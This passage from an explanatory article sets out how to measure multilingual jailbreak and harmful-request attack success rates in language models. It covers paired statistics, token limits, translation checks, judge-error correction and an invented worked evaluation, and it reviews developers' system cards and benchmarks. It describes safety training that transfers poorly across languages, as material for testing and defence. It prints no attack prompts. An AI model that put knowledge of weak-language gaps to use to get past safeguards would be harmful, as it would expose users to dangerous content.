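Testers can get more from a small sample by comparing the two languages on each request. Let b be the number of requests that succeed only in the second language, c the number that succeed only in English, and n the total. The language gap and its approximate standard error are

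$$d = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that 20 of 200 requests succeed in English and 32 in the second language, a gap of 6 points. If the tester treats the two results as separate samples, the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6 points, so the languages might not differ at all. But if 16 requests succeeded in both languages, b is 16 and c is 4, and the paired interval runs from 1.7 to 10.3 points. Pairing removes much of the noise because a request that is easy in one language is often easy in the other.

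This calculation is impossible if a study publishes only the two ASRs, since b and c depend on which requests succeeded. Testers should therefore publish the four counts for each pair of languages, or the result for every request.

The ASR measured for the worst language tends to be too high. If a model has a true ASR of 5% in each of 60 languages and a tester tries 200 unrelated prompts in each, the highest measured ASR would typically be about 9% by chance alone. Using the same requests in every language would reduce this effect but not eliminate it. The tester can correct for it by retesting the worst few languages on new requests and reporting the second result.

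Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that 50 requests can still be enough when an effect is large, and that larger sets would make already expensive research cost more. Olmo's ASR, for example, was 0.2% in English and 24.4% in Greek. Fifty requests in each language would probably have produced about 12 successes in Greek and none in English, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

### From a raw score to a corrected one

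In this invented evaluation, a tester wants to know whether a model's safety training transfers from English to a second language with a token premium of 4. The tester prepares 600 harmful requests in both languages, lets the model generate 512 tokens for each, and uses a model to judge the responses. Each row of the table adds one adjustment to those in the rows above it.

| Adjustment | Requests | English ASR | Second language ASR | Gap in points |
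|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 11.0% | 9.0% | −2.0 |
| Drop failed translations | 540 | 10.9% | 9.4% | −1.5 |
| Let responses finish | 540 | 11.3% | 17.6% | +6.3 |
| Keep requests understood in both languages | 432 | 11.3% | 19.9% | +8.6 |
| Correct for judge errors | 432 | 10.0% | 16.5% | +6.5 |

The raw scores make the model look slightly safer in the second language than in English. Native speakers reject 60 translations, but dropping those requests from both languages changes little. The token limit has a much larger effect because it cut off 5% of the English responses and half of those in the second language. When the tester lets these responses finish, the second language's attack success rate nearly doubles, and the model looks less safe in that language than in English.

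The model understood all 540 remaining requests in English but only 432 in the second language. Comparing the languages on those 432 requests widens the gap. Correcting for the judge's errors then narrows it, because the judge raises more false alarms in the second language. In an earlier round, native speakers had labelled 1,000 of this model's responses in each language. Measured against these labels, the judge catches 95% of harmful English responses and flags 2% of harmless ones, compared with 80% and 8% in the second language.

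Only the change to the token limit reverses the conclusion. The other adjustments change the size of the gap, and the last two partly cancel each other out. If the judge flagged 30 of the requests in both languages, the 95% interval for the final gap is about 1 to 12 points, allowing for chance in the choice of requests and uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The model therefore seems less safe in the second language, but the tester can't say whether the difference is trivial or large.

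The harmless twins help explain the gap. The model refused 35 of the 432 twins in English (8%) and nine in the second language (2%). It refused both harmful prompts and their harmless twins less often in the second language, so it may recognise harm there about as well as in English but be less inclined to refuse.

The same data can lead to different results depending on the claim being tested. All rates in the next table are corrected for judge errors. The first two rows use all 540 requests, and the correction in the first row assumes that the judge is as accurate on unfinished responses as on complete ones.

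| What the rate measures | English | Second language | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers when the product stops at 512 tokens | 9.6% | 2.0% | −7.6 |
| Harmful answers when responses are complete | 10.0% | 13.3% | +3.3 |
| Harmful answers to requests the model understood | 10.0% | 16.5% | +6.5 |

The second language looks much safer than English with equal tokens, but less safe with equal content. How much less safe depends on whether the claim is about users or about the safety training. The minimum standard instead compares each language with a fixed limit. Suppose the developer has promised that the ASR on understood requests won't exceed 15% in any language. The interval for English is about 7% to 13%, so English meets the standard. The interval for the second language is about 11% to 22%, so the developer can't claim that it meets the standard.

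The tester could also have reached a more precise result with fewer labels. Native speakers already had to read the responses to decide whether the model had understood, so they could have scored them for harm at the same time. If they had scored all 432 responses in each language, and the overlap between the languages had been similar, the interval would have narrowed to roughly 3 to 10 points. Correcting a model judge makes more sense when a test produces thousands of responses per language, as MSafeTemp does.

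### What developers and institutes publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 follows several of these steps. Anthropic tested both harmful and harmless requests from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and gave error margins. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests (±0.73 points) and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

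Each of these figures pools all seven languages. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, the 5.33% failure rate without a system prompt could mean 5.33% in every language, or 37% in one language and zero in the other six. The pooled figure is more informative for the chat product, whose overall failure rate is 0.47%. With the same split, the rate in any single language can be at most about 3.3%.

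The results would also be reasonably precise if they were split by language. With equal shares and similar rates, the margin of error for each language would be about ±2 points without the system prompt, which is small enough to detect a gap of the size that Olmo showed in many languages. The choice of languages is a more serious limitation, because all seven are widely spoken and none is African. By November Anthropic had published a newer card, for version 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

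OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups its results for difficult requests and for jailbreaks by type of harm and type of attack, but not by language. The results for a fixed set of jailbreaks include 95% intervals. For conversations with an automated attacker, OpenAI reports how often the model avoids giving unsafe help across a given number of attempts, which makes the attacker's budget explicit. The card also compares safety on harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones. If these results also included the language of each request, they would provide much of what the protocol requires.

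OpenAI already corrects some scores for length, though in characters instead of tokens. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the scoring criteria. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters. The same answers in French, at a length premium of 1.18, would have about 3,760 characters and lose another 1.7 points, while Chinese answers would lose fewer points because they use fewer characters. Such an adjustment can distort comparisons between languages even if it is fair within each one.

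Shared benchmarks vary more. HarmBench, which many of these studies build on, has only English requests. MSafeTemp reports results for each language, with harmless twins and confidence intervals, but it doesn't measure comprehension. The government institutes' joint test is one of the few to report how often the judge and fluent annotators disagreed in each language. The study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin measured comprehension directly.

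These refinements don't matter for most published studies, because they don't meaningfully evaluate low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies of language model safety and found that only 18 did. They searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed work published in other languages. They also note that developers don't usually list the languages a model supports, so users can't tell whether a safety claim applies to their language.

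### Costs, and the danger of correcting too much

The cheapest steps are counting tokens, raising the limit and reporting how many responses it cut off. These depend on software and require no native speakers, so a tester with no budget for annotation can still do all three. In the invented evaluation, the limit was the only factor that reversed the result.

The other steps take a lot of human time. In that evaluation, a speaker would check 600 translations and 600 twins and read 540 responses. At two minutes each, this takes 58 hours, or 116 if two speakers each do all of it. At that rate, twenty languages would need about 2,300 hours. Testers can reuse the checked requests, so much of this work is needed only once, but reading each new model's responses in all twenty languages would still take about 720 hours.

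Evaluation requires fluent speakers who can recognise harmful advice and are willing to read it for hours, and for some languages they are hard to find. Beyer and colleagues list further obstacles to multilingual testing, including judges trained mostly on English and models trained on different sets of languages, and say they are unsure how best to solve them. They suggest at least testing how well safety carries over to languages absent from a model's safety training.

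A tester with a limited budget could screen many languages with a model judge and reserve human review for a few. Those few should include languages with surprisingly low attack success rates as well as those with high rates. A model may have a low rate in Yoruba, for example, because it doesn't understand the language or because the judge can't recognise its harmful answers.

Dropping bad translations makes results comparable across languages, but it can also hide a real danger, because attackers use machine translation too and a garbled request that works is still a successful attack. Testers should therefore publish the raw attack success rate next to the corrected one and show how much each adjustment changed it.

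Evaluators should correct only for measurement errors. If splitting words into many tokens or having little training data makes a model give more harmful answers in Amharic, that explains the gap but doesn't make anyone safer. Adjusting the attack success rate for Amharic's token premium or its small amount of training text would subtract the harm that the test is meant to measure.

Correcting for judge error needs extra care when the ASR is low. If the judge flags 8% of 540 responses and its false positive rate is also 8%, the corrected ASR is zero. Some of the 43 flagged responses may still contain real instructions for causing harm, so native speakers should read them all. Chouldechova and colleagues note that before ASRs became common, testers used attacks like these to discover how a system fails. If the readers confirm even one set of weapons instructions in Amharic, the developer has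 to fix that failure, whatever the corrected rate is.
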